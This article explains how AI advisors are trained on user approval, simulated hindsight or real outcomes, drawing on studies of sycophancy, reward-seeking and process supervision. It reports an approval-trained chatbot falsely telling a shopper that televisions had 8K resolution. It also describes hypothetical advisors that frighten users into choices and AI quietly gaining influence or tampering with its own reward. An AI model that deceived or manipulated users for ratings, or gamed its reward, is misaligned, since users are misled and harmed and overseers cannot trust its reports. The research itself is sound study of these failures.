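# Training AI advisors on approval or on results, and the goals each teaches

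## Ways of giving feedback to an AI advisor, and how feedback differs from goals

An AI advisor is an AI system that gives advice a person may or may not act on. Most of today's advisors are general-purpose chatbots, which people ask about contracts and symptoms as well as recipes. To study this use, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sampled one million conversations from March and April 2026, kept roughly 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and ran a classifier to find those in which people wanted personal guidance. People act on the advice they get at least some of the time. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, reviews an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships, and another by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted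 moral advice that came with a bad justification.

Training a model to give good advice is difficult because the value of advice depends on what happens after someone follows it, which the developer learns late or never. A developer can ask the user to rate the advice immediately, wait for the results, have an expert judge the advice before anyone follows it, or skip scoring and train the model to imitate good human advisers. These methods reward different behaviour. Whether they also give the model different goals is a separate and more contested question.

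### From text predictor to advisor

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. The pretrained model can continue a solicitor's letter as easily as a crank's forum post. Developers then post-train it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the two stages of post-training that the company used for ChatGPT. The model first learns to reproduce ideal responses written by humans or existing models, and then goes through reinforcement learning. It writes several responses to a prompt, the responses are rated, and an update makes the higher-rated ones more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. OpenAI combines many signals into the rating, including whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

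The grader, which scores the advisor's replies, can be a person, an automatic test, or a second model trained to predict what people would prefer. Grading with such a model is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People are too slow to score every reply in a training run, so developers collect a set of human preferences, fit a reward model to them, and adjust the language model to score well with the reward model, as described in *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025). Anthropic's crowd workers still do preference selection, among other jobs, according to its June 2026 documentation for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, distinguishes training against a learned judge, which teaches taste, from training against a program such as a unit test. Advice is mostly a matter of taste in this sense, since no unit test can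 settle a question such as whether someone should sign a lease.

Training can reinforce only what the model already produces occasionally. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded small models for producing one exact film quotation. A model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably, after some 40 training steps without progress. Another that started at about 0.5% never learned. These thresholds are specific to that toy task, and the paper also reports that rewarding partial progress can teach a model things it almost never did before. The usual objective also subtracts from the reward a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so the model's original habits keep some influence whatever scores it receives.

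### When someone judges the advice, and how far credit flows

The kinds of feedback on offer differ, first of all, in timing.

*Immediate approval* is a rating of the advice at the end of the conversation, before anyone knows its consequences. The thumbs-up button is the clearest example. In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it flattered, agreed with or validated users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, though it blamed a combination of changes.

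*Far-sighted approval* also comes before the consequences, but from a careful overseer who judges how good a step is in the long run before anyone carries it out. *Process-based feedback* scores each step of the work without waiting for the final result. For example, an overseer might check whether the advisor asked what the rent was and compared it with plausible takings. The two overlap a good deal, since an overseer who looks ahead will often judge the work step by step.

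*Outcome feedback* is a training signal computed from what happened after the advice or action, such as a year's profit. *Hindsight feedback*, like immediate approval, is a judgement, but the person or model rates the advice after seeing its real or simulated consequences. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, a move from immediate approval towards hindsight feedback.

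*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the difference between the on-the-spot rating and the hindsight rating. It defines the user's utility as the discounted sum of how well things go for him, by his own preferences, over the period after the conversation. The *foresight value* is the utility he expects given his beliefs when the conversation ends. The *hindsight value* is the expectation of the same utility under a model of the world that takes no input from what the advisor wrote. Because the advisor shapes the user's beliefs during the conversation, it can raise the foresight value without improving anything in his life.

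*Imitation training* does not fit into this ordering because nobody scores the model's output. Instead, the model learns to produce what a human, with or without AI help, would have produced.

Timing is only half of the matter. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with its own score and with the scores of later steps too. If $r_i$ is the score at step $i$, training favours whatever makes

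$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

large, where $\gamma$, at most 1, discounts the future. *Short-sighted optimisation* keeps the first term and drops the rest, so that each step earns only its own feedback. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine it with far-sighted approval.

Suppose an advisor opens by asking what the user's children would live on if the business failed. A grader might give this unremarkable question 5 out of 10. Two messages later, the frightened user agrees to a plan he would otherwise have refused, and the plan makes money. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the question some of the credit for that result, so training makes frightening questions more common. Short-sighted optimisation rewards the question only with its grade of 5, regardless of what happens later.

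The timing of feedback and how far back its credit extends can vary independently. A rating at the end of a long chat is early because it comes before anyone has acted on the advice, but its credit can still extend back to the first message. In their main comparisons, Farquhar and colleagues kept the scores identical and changed only how far back the credit extended, and this alone changed what the models learned.

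Real designs combine these elements. Ought, a research organisation that argued in 2022 for supervising process over outcomes, described three versions of a business advisor. One learns from business returns which trades, product launches and hires look good in hindsight. Another imitates actions that a human supervisor, using AI tools to evaluate them thoroughly, judges good in advance. The third, a compromise, imitates human choices made in advance and uses a predictor of long-term results only to choose among options that look about equally good. Ought counted this kind of imitation as process supervision, but it differs from process-based feedback, which scores the advisor's own decisions instead of having it copy someone else's.

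### A lease for a café

A user asks whether to sign a lease for a café. The advisor might candidly warn him that the café would not be profitable, and he drops the idea. It might encourage him, and he signs. Or it might play on his fears until he gives up the café and buys into a profitable franchise. The figures below are invented and show results in dollars after a year.

| Reply | Human advisers give it | User's rating on the spot | Measured result | Careful overseer's score |
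|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid warning | 6 times in 10 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Cheerful encouragement | 3 times in 10 | 9 | −30,000 | 3 |
| Steering into the franchise | 1 time in 10 | 7 | +20,000 | 4, or 9 if she misses the pressure |

Suppose a model starts with the human advisers' habits. A common training method compares each reply's score with the average for the same prompt and makes replies that score above it more likely. When the score is immediate approval, the average is 7. Encouragement becomes more likely and the warning less likely, while the likelihood of steering, which scores exactly 7, does not change at first.

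With outcome feedback, the average result is a loss of 7,000. The warning and steering both do better than that, so early training teaches both caution and pressure. Once the advisor rarely gives the ruinous encouragement, the average rises above zero. The warning is then below average, and only steering continues to gain.

If the overseer notices the pressure, her scores average 6.1, and only the warning scores above that. If she misses it, the average is 6.6, and both the warning and the steering reply go up.

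Where training ends depends on the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the objective that Clay and colleagues give, a constant $c$ sets that strength relative to the scores. The best achievable mix of replies gives each reply a share proportional to its starting share times $e^{r/c}$, where $r$ is its score. The next table sets $c$ at one rating point when the score is a rating, and at 10,000 dollars when it is the measured result.

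| Training signal | Warning | Encouragement | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human advisers | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Immediate approval | 9% | 87% | 4% |
| Outcome feedback | 44% | 1% | 55% |
| Far-sighted approval, pressure noticed | 99% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Far-sighted approval, pressure missed | 69% | under 1% | 31% |

In the last row, the overseer prefers the manipulative reply, but the model still gives the warning about two times in three, because human advisers rarely steer people like this and the penalty keeps the model close to their habits. A flaw in the grader does more damage when the model is optimised harder against it. Halving $c$ doubles the weight of the scores, and steering then becomes more likely than the warning, 55% to 45%. Under outcome feedback, the same change brings steering to 90%.

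The table has no column for hindsight feedback because the result depends on what the user comes to understand. He would presumably lower his rating of the encouragement after losing 30,000. His rating of the franchise advice is harder to predict, since he may be delighted with the profit or may have worked out by then how the advisor talked him into it. Hindsight may not help him judge the warning, because he never sees the café fail and may go on thinking it would have been fine.

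The steering reply left the user 20,000 better off, and if money were all he cared about, there might be little wrong with reinforcing it. But he asked about a café, and the measure doesn't record whether he wanted a franchise or how the advisor got him into one. A defender of outcome feedback can propose measuring more, such as his satisfaction with his work, which leaves the question of whether anyone can measure enough.

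### Reward and inner goal

So far the example covers only the models' behaviour. This doesn't show that the model in the second row wants to please, or that the one in the third row wants its users to make money.

Reward is a number that the training procedure uses to adjust the model. An *inner goal* is what the trained model is disposed to pursue. Training makes whatever produced the high-scoring replies more likely to run again, without measuring the model's goal, and quite different dispositions can produce the same reply. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) say a model has goals only if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Their 2025 revision still described how far existing networks do this as an open question. A model can also score well through habits of phrasing,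 without pursuing any outcome.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. In one example, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent in a simple game for opening boxes, each of which used up one key. In training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the researchers changed the game to have more keys than boxes, the agent went on competently collecting keys, most of which now opened nothing. The reward had been correct throughout, but in training it fitted "open boxes" and "collect keys" equally well. This failure is called *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a model competently pursues, in a new situation, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. It differs from *reward hacking*, in which the scoring is at fault and the model earns a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

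The encouraging café advisor could likewise have picked up a cheerful manner, a goal of pleasing the user, or a goal of satisfying whatever grades it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the last of these *reward-seeking*, meaning that the model represents its grader and lets beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour, even against what users or developers want. They point out that a reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Better scoring alone therefore does not tell them apart.

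The choice of feedback still affects which goals a model learns. Ngo and colleagues use the rule of thumb that, other things equal, a model is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal goes along with reward. By that rule, an advisor rewarded for users' profits is more likely to learn to care about profits than one whose reward never depended on them. A model may also learn something broader than the behaviour that was rewarded. In *Claude's Constitution*, the document in which Anthropic sets out the character it intends for its models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that does not serve the person. They worry that the model would generalise to being the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. This is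 a developer's working understanding and not an experimental result, but if it is right, rewarding one cheerful reply about a lease may teach a model something about how to treat people in general.

People who work on these methods disagree about which signal to use. Some would judge advice by its results, and others would judge it before anyone acts on it. A third group prefers imitation and prediction to reward, and a fourth doubts that any choice of signal settles a model's eventual goals. Much of the disagreement is about three questions. Does training on approval teach only flattery, or does it also lead to manipulation and worse? Does training on results give an advisor goals beyond its task, so that it starts trying to bring about states of the world? Can developers use what they learn from results without rewarding the model for pursuing them?

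## The case for judging advice by its results

People ask for advice to help them make decisions, and its value depends on what it leads to. On this view, a reply that delights the user but costs him his savings is bad advice, however he rates it that evening. Liang and colleagues have developed this position in the most detail. Their objection to immediate approval would hold even if every rater were careful and honest. Someone who rates advice at the end of a conversation has to guess how things will turn out, and his guess depends partly on what the advisor has just told him. An advisor can therefore raise its rating by improving his prospects or by making him too hopeful about them, and making him too hopeful is often easier.

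### A forecast that the advisor can distort

Their formal argument starts when the conversation ends, at time $k$. From then on the user acts for himself. At each time $t$ the world is in some state $s_t$, he takes an action $a_t$, and a reward $r$ measures how well the result suits his preferences $\theta$. His utility is the discounted sum of these rewards over the next $N$ steps:

$$U = \sum_{t=k}^{k+N} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t; \theta)$$

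Nobody knows $U$ when the conversation ends. The foresight and hindsight values both average it over the states that the world might be in, but they take their probabilities from different places:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s_k \sim b(z)}\big[EU(s_k, z)\big] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s_k \sim P}\big[EU(s_k, z)\big]$$

Here $z$ is the user's state of mind after the conversation, $b(z)$ is what he believes about the world, and $P$ is the corresponding estimate from a separate world model, which predicts how events unfold. $EU(s_k, z)$ is the utility he can expect if the world really is in state $s_k$.

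The user's state of mind appears in both formulas because it determines what he will do. If he believes the café will thrive, he signs the lease. In the foresight value, his state of mind also sets the probabilities, so the belief that leads him to sign also makes signing look wise. To keep the influence on his actions but remove the influence on the forecast, Liang and colleagues take the probabilities from a world model that never sees what the advisor wrote. If the world model is itself a language model, the developer leaves the conversation out of its prompt.

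The argument allows for mistakes in the world model. These mistakes do not depend on the advisor's wording, so training gives the advisor no incentive to make them worse. But if the world model overestimates how well cafés do, hindsight training will still teach the advisor to get people to open them. The advisor can also still raise its score by changing what the user does, so it remains an open question whether hindsight feedback rewards steering him.

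A theorem in the same paper deals with how long the rater has to wait. Suppose the reward at each step lies between $\underline{r}$ and $\bar{r}$. A rater who sees only the first $N$ steps misjudges the difference between two courses of events by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar{r} - \underline{r})}{1 - \gamma}$$

Liang and colleagues assume a noisily rational rater, who picks the better of two outcomes more reliably the further apart they are. As $N$ grows, the rater's choices approach those of someone who has seen everything. How fast this happens depends heavily on the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards that span one point, the bound is 9 for a rater who sees nothing beyond the conversation, about 1.1 after 20 steps and less than 0.05 after 50. At 0.99, which might suit a decision that plays out over years, it starts at 99 and is still about 60 after 50 steps.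 The theorem also assumes that the rater sees what really happened, so it does not cover errors in a simulation.

### Training on simulated hindsight

Giving real people bad advice to observe the consequences would be slow and unethical. Liang and colleagues instead propose Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, which simulates the consequences before asking for a rating.

They tried it on chatbots that help people choose restaurants, online courses, or products in an online shop. In the shop, the customer chooses among three options from one of ten product categories. Each has a price and eight features, such as a television's resolution and refresh rate, though the listing may leave a feature unspecified. The chatbot sees the whole listing. The customer knows which feature he must have and sometimes knows the prices, but has to ask about the rest.

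During training, a simulated customer talks to the chatbot and then buys one of the options or leaves. The world model determines whether his purchase has the feature he required. Once he learns the result, he compares the service with a rival store's, and his preference becomes training data. Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, plays both the customer and the world model. The chatbots are the much smaller Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and each task supplies 10,000 comparisons. To reproduce ordinary RLHF, the researchers have the customer state his preference before he learns the outcome.

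They then score the trained chatbots with a utility rule. A chatbot scores 0 if the customer leaves without buying anything and −1 if the customer buys something unsuitable. If the purchase is suitable, the score is the lowest price among the suitable options divided by the price paid. In one conversation, the customer wanted a television that could play 3D films, and the two suitable sets were priced at $1,475 and $1,807. Buying the cheaper set scores 1, and buying the more expensive one scores 1,475/1,807, or about 0.82.

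In another conversation, the customer needed 8K resolution and none of the three televisions had it. Any purchase would score −1 and buying nothing would score 0, so his best choice was to buy nothing. The approval-trained chatbot told him that two of the sets were 8K, while the hindsight-trained one told him that none were. Suppose, for illustration, that he is 90% sure the false claim is true and plans to buy the cheaper of the two sets. He then expects a score of $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$. If he hears the truth, he expects 0. Compared with the truth, the lie raises the score he expects by 0.8, but in hindsight it leaves him a full point worse off.

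The averages followed the same pattern. On a scale from −1 to 1, simulated customers of the approval-trained Llama-2-7B gave it an average rating of 0.97, while their utility averaged −0.71. With hindsight training, the rating was 0.41 and the utility 0.18. These results used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores fresh replies with a reward model. With DPO, which learns directly from a fixed set of comparisons, utility was less negative after approval training (−0.51) and again 0.18 after hindsight training. When the small chatbot's own model replaced the 70-billion-parameter one as the simulator, PPO still produced a utility of 0.12, which supports the claim that a mediocre world model is good enough, at least in the shop task. In the restaurant and course tasks, approval training again raised satisfaction and lowered utility, and hindsight training raised utility.

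Liang and colleagues also report a case in which hindsight training failed. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two of the options had them, at $950 and $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot told him that only the $950 machine was suitable, and he bought it, for a utility of 0.81. The chatbot had been trained with *partial hindsight*, in which the customer learns only about the product he bought. He gets the racks he was promised, so he has no reason to complain. Under *oracle hindsight* he learns about all the options, including the cheaper machine, but real buyers seldom get that much information.

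### What people thought before and after

The researchers recruited 200 participants online. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people dealt with an approval-trained Llama-3-8B and ten with a hindsight-trained one. Participants could ask about the feature they needed or about the price. They read replies that the model had generated in advance, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it. The researchers used these choices to calculate a regret rate.

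| Average result | Trained on immediate approval | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The top row may be the most useful to a developer. Before the outcome was known, people could hardly tell the chatbots apart, so a company that collected only on-the-spot ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. The gaps in the other three rows are large and very unlikely to be due to chance. On-the-spot ratings of the hindsight-trained chatbot also correlated with utility, while those of the approval-trained chatbot did not. Immediate approval can apparently indicate quality until a developer trains a model to maximise it.

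This is good evidence about a narrow situation. Participants earned $1.10 for about five minutes and shopped for products they would never own, to meet requirements the researchers had assigned. Those who left without buying learned nothing further, so the study could not show whether people come to resent a chatbot that talks them out of a good purchase. The warning about the café has the same problem.

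The simulated raters agreed fairly well with people. In a separate check, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios, and the majority preference matched the language model's every time. The model's purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. But ten scenarios is a small sample, and a majority vote hides disagreement between individuals, which matters more in advice about choosing a career than in advice about buying a dishwasher.

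The training also affected behaviour on tasks other than shopping. Liang and colleagues took Llama-3-8B models trained only on shopping and ran them on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can spot made-up content, and on TrustLLM, a broader set of trustworthiness tests.

| Test | Before training | After approval training | After hindsight training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
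| TrustLLM, hallucination (average) | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| TrustLLM, sycophancy (lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |
| TrustLLM, refusal to reveal private email addresses | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

The results in the table are more mixed than the strong generalisation beyond the training domain that Liang and colleagues describe. In the HaluEval row, nearly all of the gap between the trained models arises because approval training made the model worse, while hindsight training left it about where it started. The gains in the hallucination and privacy rows of TrustLLM are improvements on the original model, but the change in sycophancy is slight. Still, it is notable that 10,000 comparisons between shopping conversations changed these scores at all, and that the two kinds of feedback moved most of them in opposite directions.

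### When the simulator has to guess

These experiments all used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the consequences in them amounted to one fact about a product. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulation, and that people with different tastes and tolerance for risk will value the same outcome differently.

When a user is buying a television, the simulated outcome can rest on a known fact, because the listing records whether the set has 8K resolution. For advice about leasing space for a café, the simulator has to forecast whether a café on that street will survive its first winter, so the user who rates the advice "in hindsight" is reacting to a forecast. That may still be an improvement, because the advisor's sales pitch did not shape the forecast. But the method is then only as good as the simulator's forecasts, and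 it has a much smaller advantage over a careful overseer who thinks ahead.

Other researchers have simulated longer chains of events and run into the same limit. *CollabLLM* (2025) simulates how the rest of a conversation might go and rewards a reply for its effect on the whole conversation, but doesn't consider what happens afterward. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks much further ahead. It uses a language model to list events that might follow if people took a piece of advice, then events that might follow those, and to estimate the likelihood and severity of each. The model then describes how the worst affected groups would fare, and the advisor rewrites its answer in response. The rewritten answers can also serve as training data. On a new set of 100 innocent-looking requests that could lead to indirect harm, the method improved results by over 20%.

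Sun and colleagues point out that the simulator need not share human values, because it only predicts events and makes no decisions. Its predictions do need to be correct, but the benchmarks they used measure whether answers look safer, not whether the predicted events would have happened. The advantage also varied between benchmarks. With GPT-4o-mini as both advisor and simulator, answers beat those from a rival method 99% of the time on one safety benchmark, but on another they won only 50% of the time and lost 39%.

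### Optimising for well-being

The alternative to simulation is to ask people later how things went. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, want every provider to offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that does this. They would leave coding and summarising to ordinary preference training, since a user can judge a summary when he reads it. They are concerned with relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals, where a good mentor is valuable partly because he will tell people what they would rather not hear.

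Anderson and colleagues define well-being as how much an interaction supports a person's life over a longer period, which can include discomfort now. A developer who adopts this aim has to decide over what period to measure it, whose interests count besides the user's, and what role the advisor should play. Anderson and colleagues suggest letting the user choose between a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks along with him, and a coach that challenges him. The coach would briefly explain its objections, and the user could overrule it.

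Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. The reply "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may well be true. But repeating that reassurance over several weeks can keep him from facing the situation, and rating each reply on its own would not penalise this pattern. They describe three ways to build a training signal that would.

The most direct way to train an advisor on results is to compare whole conversations by how they turned out, preferring those that left people with less regret or more clarity. This also takes the most work, because someone has to collect the outcomes over weeks or months. It takes less work to train a model to predict the outcome from a partial conversation and use its predictions as reward along the way. The predictions help assign credit to individual replies, but someone still has to decide which outcome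 to predict. The easiest method is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to consider the other person's perspective. Researchers would first have to check that these features predict better lives.

The signals that are easier to collect are also further from results. A developer who rewards perspective-taking judges advice before anyone acts on it, and uses outcomes only to decide what to look for. This may be the most practical version of the proposal, but it accepts much of the argument for judging advice in advance. Anderson and colleagues wrote a position paper and did not train such a model, so nobody yet knows how well any of the three signals would work for life advice.

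### Measuring what advice did

The trial of personal advice mentioned earlier shows how hard it is to measure the results of advice, even with a large sample and random assignment. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited 2,302 people to match the British population. Most participants discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group chatted with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of those given personal advice reported following it.

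Right after the conversation, the people who had discussed their problems felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up three weeks later. Training on well-being measured the same day would have taught the model to steer people away from their problems, and the later measurement would have given it no difference to learn from. This partly supports the case for outcome feedback, since it suggests that popular advice does little good and that only a delayed measure would reveal this. But the effects may also be too small to detect easily. Detecting a difference of a twentieth of a standard deviation between two styles of advice takes about 6,300 people in each group at the usual standards of statistical power, and training has to compare far more than two styles.

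Luettgau and colleagues found that people who followed the advice improved more than those who did not, but the same was true of people who followed tips about their hobbies. Motivated people may be more likely both to follow advice and to get better. Or, because the study relied on participants' own word for whether they had followed the advice, people who like to please researchers may have reported both. A developer who rewarded the model whenever someone who followed its advice reported feeling better would be rewarding it largely for its users' motivation.

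Profits are easier to measure than well-being, but they have a similar problem. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave randomly chosen Kenyan business owners access to an assistant built on GPT-4. The version in *Management Science*, which measured revenues and profits, could not rule out an average effect of zero. Owners whose businesses were already doing well gained just over 15%, while those who were struggling did about 8% worse. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they chose different suggestions and carried them out differently.

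Results can be a good guide to the quality of advice even though the same advice earned opposite scores, because an advisor should consider what a client will do with a suggestion. If struggling owners tend to choose the suggestions that hurt them, a good advisor would stop offering those, and only results would have revealed the problem. To learn this from profits, however, an advisor would need many comparable owners and a way of knowing which kind of owner it was talking to.

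*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a Google-led paper on the lasting effects of chatbots, describes the drawbacks of each way of gathering such data. In controlled trials, people drop out, behave differently because they know they are being watched, and usually take part for only a few weeks. Records of ordinary use are more natural, but they cannot establish cause and effect, and AI companies keep most of them private. Simulated users are cheap and safe, but they become less realistic the longer the simulation runs. Mitchell and colleagues still want to use long-term measures as training feedback, including some from models that infer a person's psychological state from what he writes. They warn that these inferences are only rough approximations. Liang and colleagues' argument implies another risk. If a measure depends on how the user talks to the advisor,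 the advisor can influence it through conversation, just as it can influence an immediate rating.

Delay is a problem even when the measurement is perfect. The café's first-year accounts arrive a year after the conversation, when the developer has probably replaced the model that gave the advice. Anderson and colleagues suggest following up after a few days or weeks, using the results first for evaluation and only later for training. These follow-ups arrive soon enough to be useful, but they miss results that take longer to appear. They also require people to report back on their private lives. Anderson and colleagues would make this voluntary and collect as little as possible, which would protect privacy but make the data even sparser and draw it from an unrepresentative group.

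Someone also has to choose how to measure results, and small choices have large effects. Suppose a developer trained an advisor directly on the utility rule from the shopping study. A customer needs a certain feature, two of the options lack it, and the listing for the third doesn't specify. If the chance that the third option has the feature is $p$, buying it scores $p - (1 - p)$ on average, which beats buying nothing whenever $p$ is above one half. If the rule subtracted 3 points for an unsuitable purchase instead of 1, the advisor should recommend the third option only when $p$ is above three quarters. The right penalty depends on how much trouble a return would be for this customer, which the developer does not know. Having the customer rate the purchase in hindsight avoids this problem, because he judges the result himself. But his standards may have changed by then. Mitchell and colleagues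 note that people's goals shift over months of use, while the formal argument for hindsight treats his preferences as fixed.

Critics say it is paternalistic for a company to decide what a good life is and train its products to promote it. Anderson and colleagues answer that users would choose the mode, see what it optimises for and be free to leave it, though they admit that defaults and labels would still steer people. They also argue that leaving things alone isn't neutral, because companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which affect people's lives in the long run, and nobody audits those effects.

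## The case for judging advice before anyone acts on it

Some researchers would refuse to train an advisor on results even if every café's accounts arrived on time, without errors and at no cost. They object that training on results reinforces whatever produced the result, including methods that nobody noticed or would have accepted. An advisor that frightens a user into giving up his café for a profitable franchise is rewarded as much as one that reaches the same profit by going through the figures with him. These researchers prefer far-sighted approval, which rewards advice for how good it looks to a careful overseer before anyone acts on it.

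An overseer can reward a good idea only if she can see that it is good, so an advisor trained on her approval will not learn to give excellent advice that she can't understand. Defenders of this approach accept the drawback but think it is smaller than their critics do.

### Approving actions instead of setting goals

Paul Christiano, who later helped develop RLHF, described the basic design in 2014, using an imagined AI called Arthur and an overseer called Hugh. Before acting, Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano called such a system an *approval-directed agent*. If Arthur plays chess this way, he makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win. Arthur acts on an idea only if it looks good to both of them, so the weaker of the two limits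 how well he plays.

Christiano thought this was worth accepting, partly because mistakes would probably be easier to notice. An AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake, since its user would correct it. But if Hugh, the overseer, is tired and rates actions carelessly, his agent Arthur becomes careless too, and Hugh will probably notice. Hugh also doesn't have to decide in advance what Arthur should do in every situation, because Arthur can estimate Hugh's approval as each situation arises. Hugh can also use AI assistance to judge actions that he couldn't judge alone, so his oversight can improve as Arthur does.

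Even an attentive overseer has to choose her rating scale carefully. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. He thinks it has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, Arthur expects 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for stopping, so he crosses. This scale reflects which action is probably best, but not how bad a mistake would be. If Hugh instead gave −1,000 for driving onto a bridge that collapses, Arthur would expect $0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-1000) = -9.01$ for crossing, and he would stop. Similarly, if someone overseeing a business advisor rates advice about a lease only by whether she would sign, the advisor doesn't learn how much the user could lose.

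### Checking the work when the results are out of reach

Ought came to a similar position for a practical reason. It wanted AI to help with long-range forecasting, policy and personal planning, where results arrive late or never. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* defines process-based systems as those that break tasks down in ways humans can understand, with direct supervision of the reasoning steps. One of its examples is deciding whether to take iron supplements. The advisor first clarifies what benefit the person wants and searches for studies. It keeps only randomised trials, or reviews of them, that are not badly biased and that tested people like him, then summarises them. A reviewer can check each step the same day, whereas it might take months to learn whether the supplements helped, and one person's experience would prove little.

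Ought also argued that an AI cannot game an outcome measure if nobody trains it on one. It illustrated this with three versions of a business advisor. The outcome-based version learns from business returns and resembles MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go and chess without human examples. One part of MuZero looks like a model of the world, but training adjusts all the parts together to raise the expected reward, so that part need not represent anything a person could interpret. An advisor built this way might recommend against hiring someone without the owner being able to find out why.

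In the process-based version, the advisor copies decisions that a supervisor with AI tools judged good before anyone acted on them, so at least one person had reasons for them. The compromise version uses predicted long-term results only to choose among options that look about equally good to the supervisor. This limits the damage a bad measure of results can do, because the advisor can never choose an option that the supervisor would have rejected, though it could still favour acceptable-looking options with a flaw that she missed.

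Ought expected commercial pressure to favor training on results instead. Once a system has an overall score, developers can almost always raise it by training all the parts together on that score, but the parts then stop doing the separate jobs that made them understandable. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained end to end had already replaced more structured ones.

Ivan Vendrov questioned whether process-based systems stay easier to understand as they grow. If he knows which outcome a system was optimised for, and in what environment, he thinks he can probably predict its failures better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. He concluded that scarce human supervision might be better used to specify the outcome. This is a good objection to Ought's version, which depends on people understanding how the whole system fits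 together. It is weaker if the overseer only has to judge each piece of advice.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, favoured a version that needs less transparency than Ought's. In the reconstruction by Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, the AI thinks without access to people or the live internet, then proposes a step, such as sending an email. Usually the system carries out the step. Occasionally the developers pause it and judge the proposal without carrying it out, and their judgement adjusts only the thinking the AI has done since its previous step. No training signal therefore passes through a period in which real-world actions play out. The AI may still think for five hours in a way that nobody can follow, which Ought would have wanted to avoid.

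Judging advice before anyone acts on it is meant to keep training from gradually reinforcing unintended behaviour. Suppose an AI happens to acquire a little money or influence that it should not have, and does better at its task as a result. If training rewards the better performance, such behaviour becomes more common and eventually more skilful, and the developers may never notice. Training that gives no credit for real consequences does not reinforce the behaviour in this way. Karnofsky, replying to Byrnes in *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*, suggested that if developers don't specifically reinforce unintended behaviour, there is a chance they won't get it.

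### Future approval and present standards

An AI that tries to win approval could be dangerous because it might manipulate the person judging it. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on when that person judges its advice. In *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), Abram Demski explained this by comparing it to *wireheading*, in which an AI interferes with the source of its own reward.

In the simplest kind of wireheading, an AI that tries to maximise the output of a reward function rewrites the function to give higher numbers. But if the AI uses its current function to evaluate plans, rewriting the function scores badly, because doing so achieves nothing that the current function rewards. Demski called this the easy problem of wireheading.

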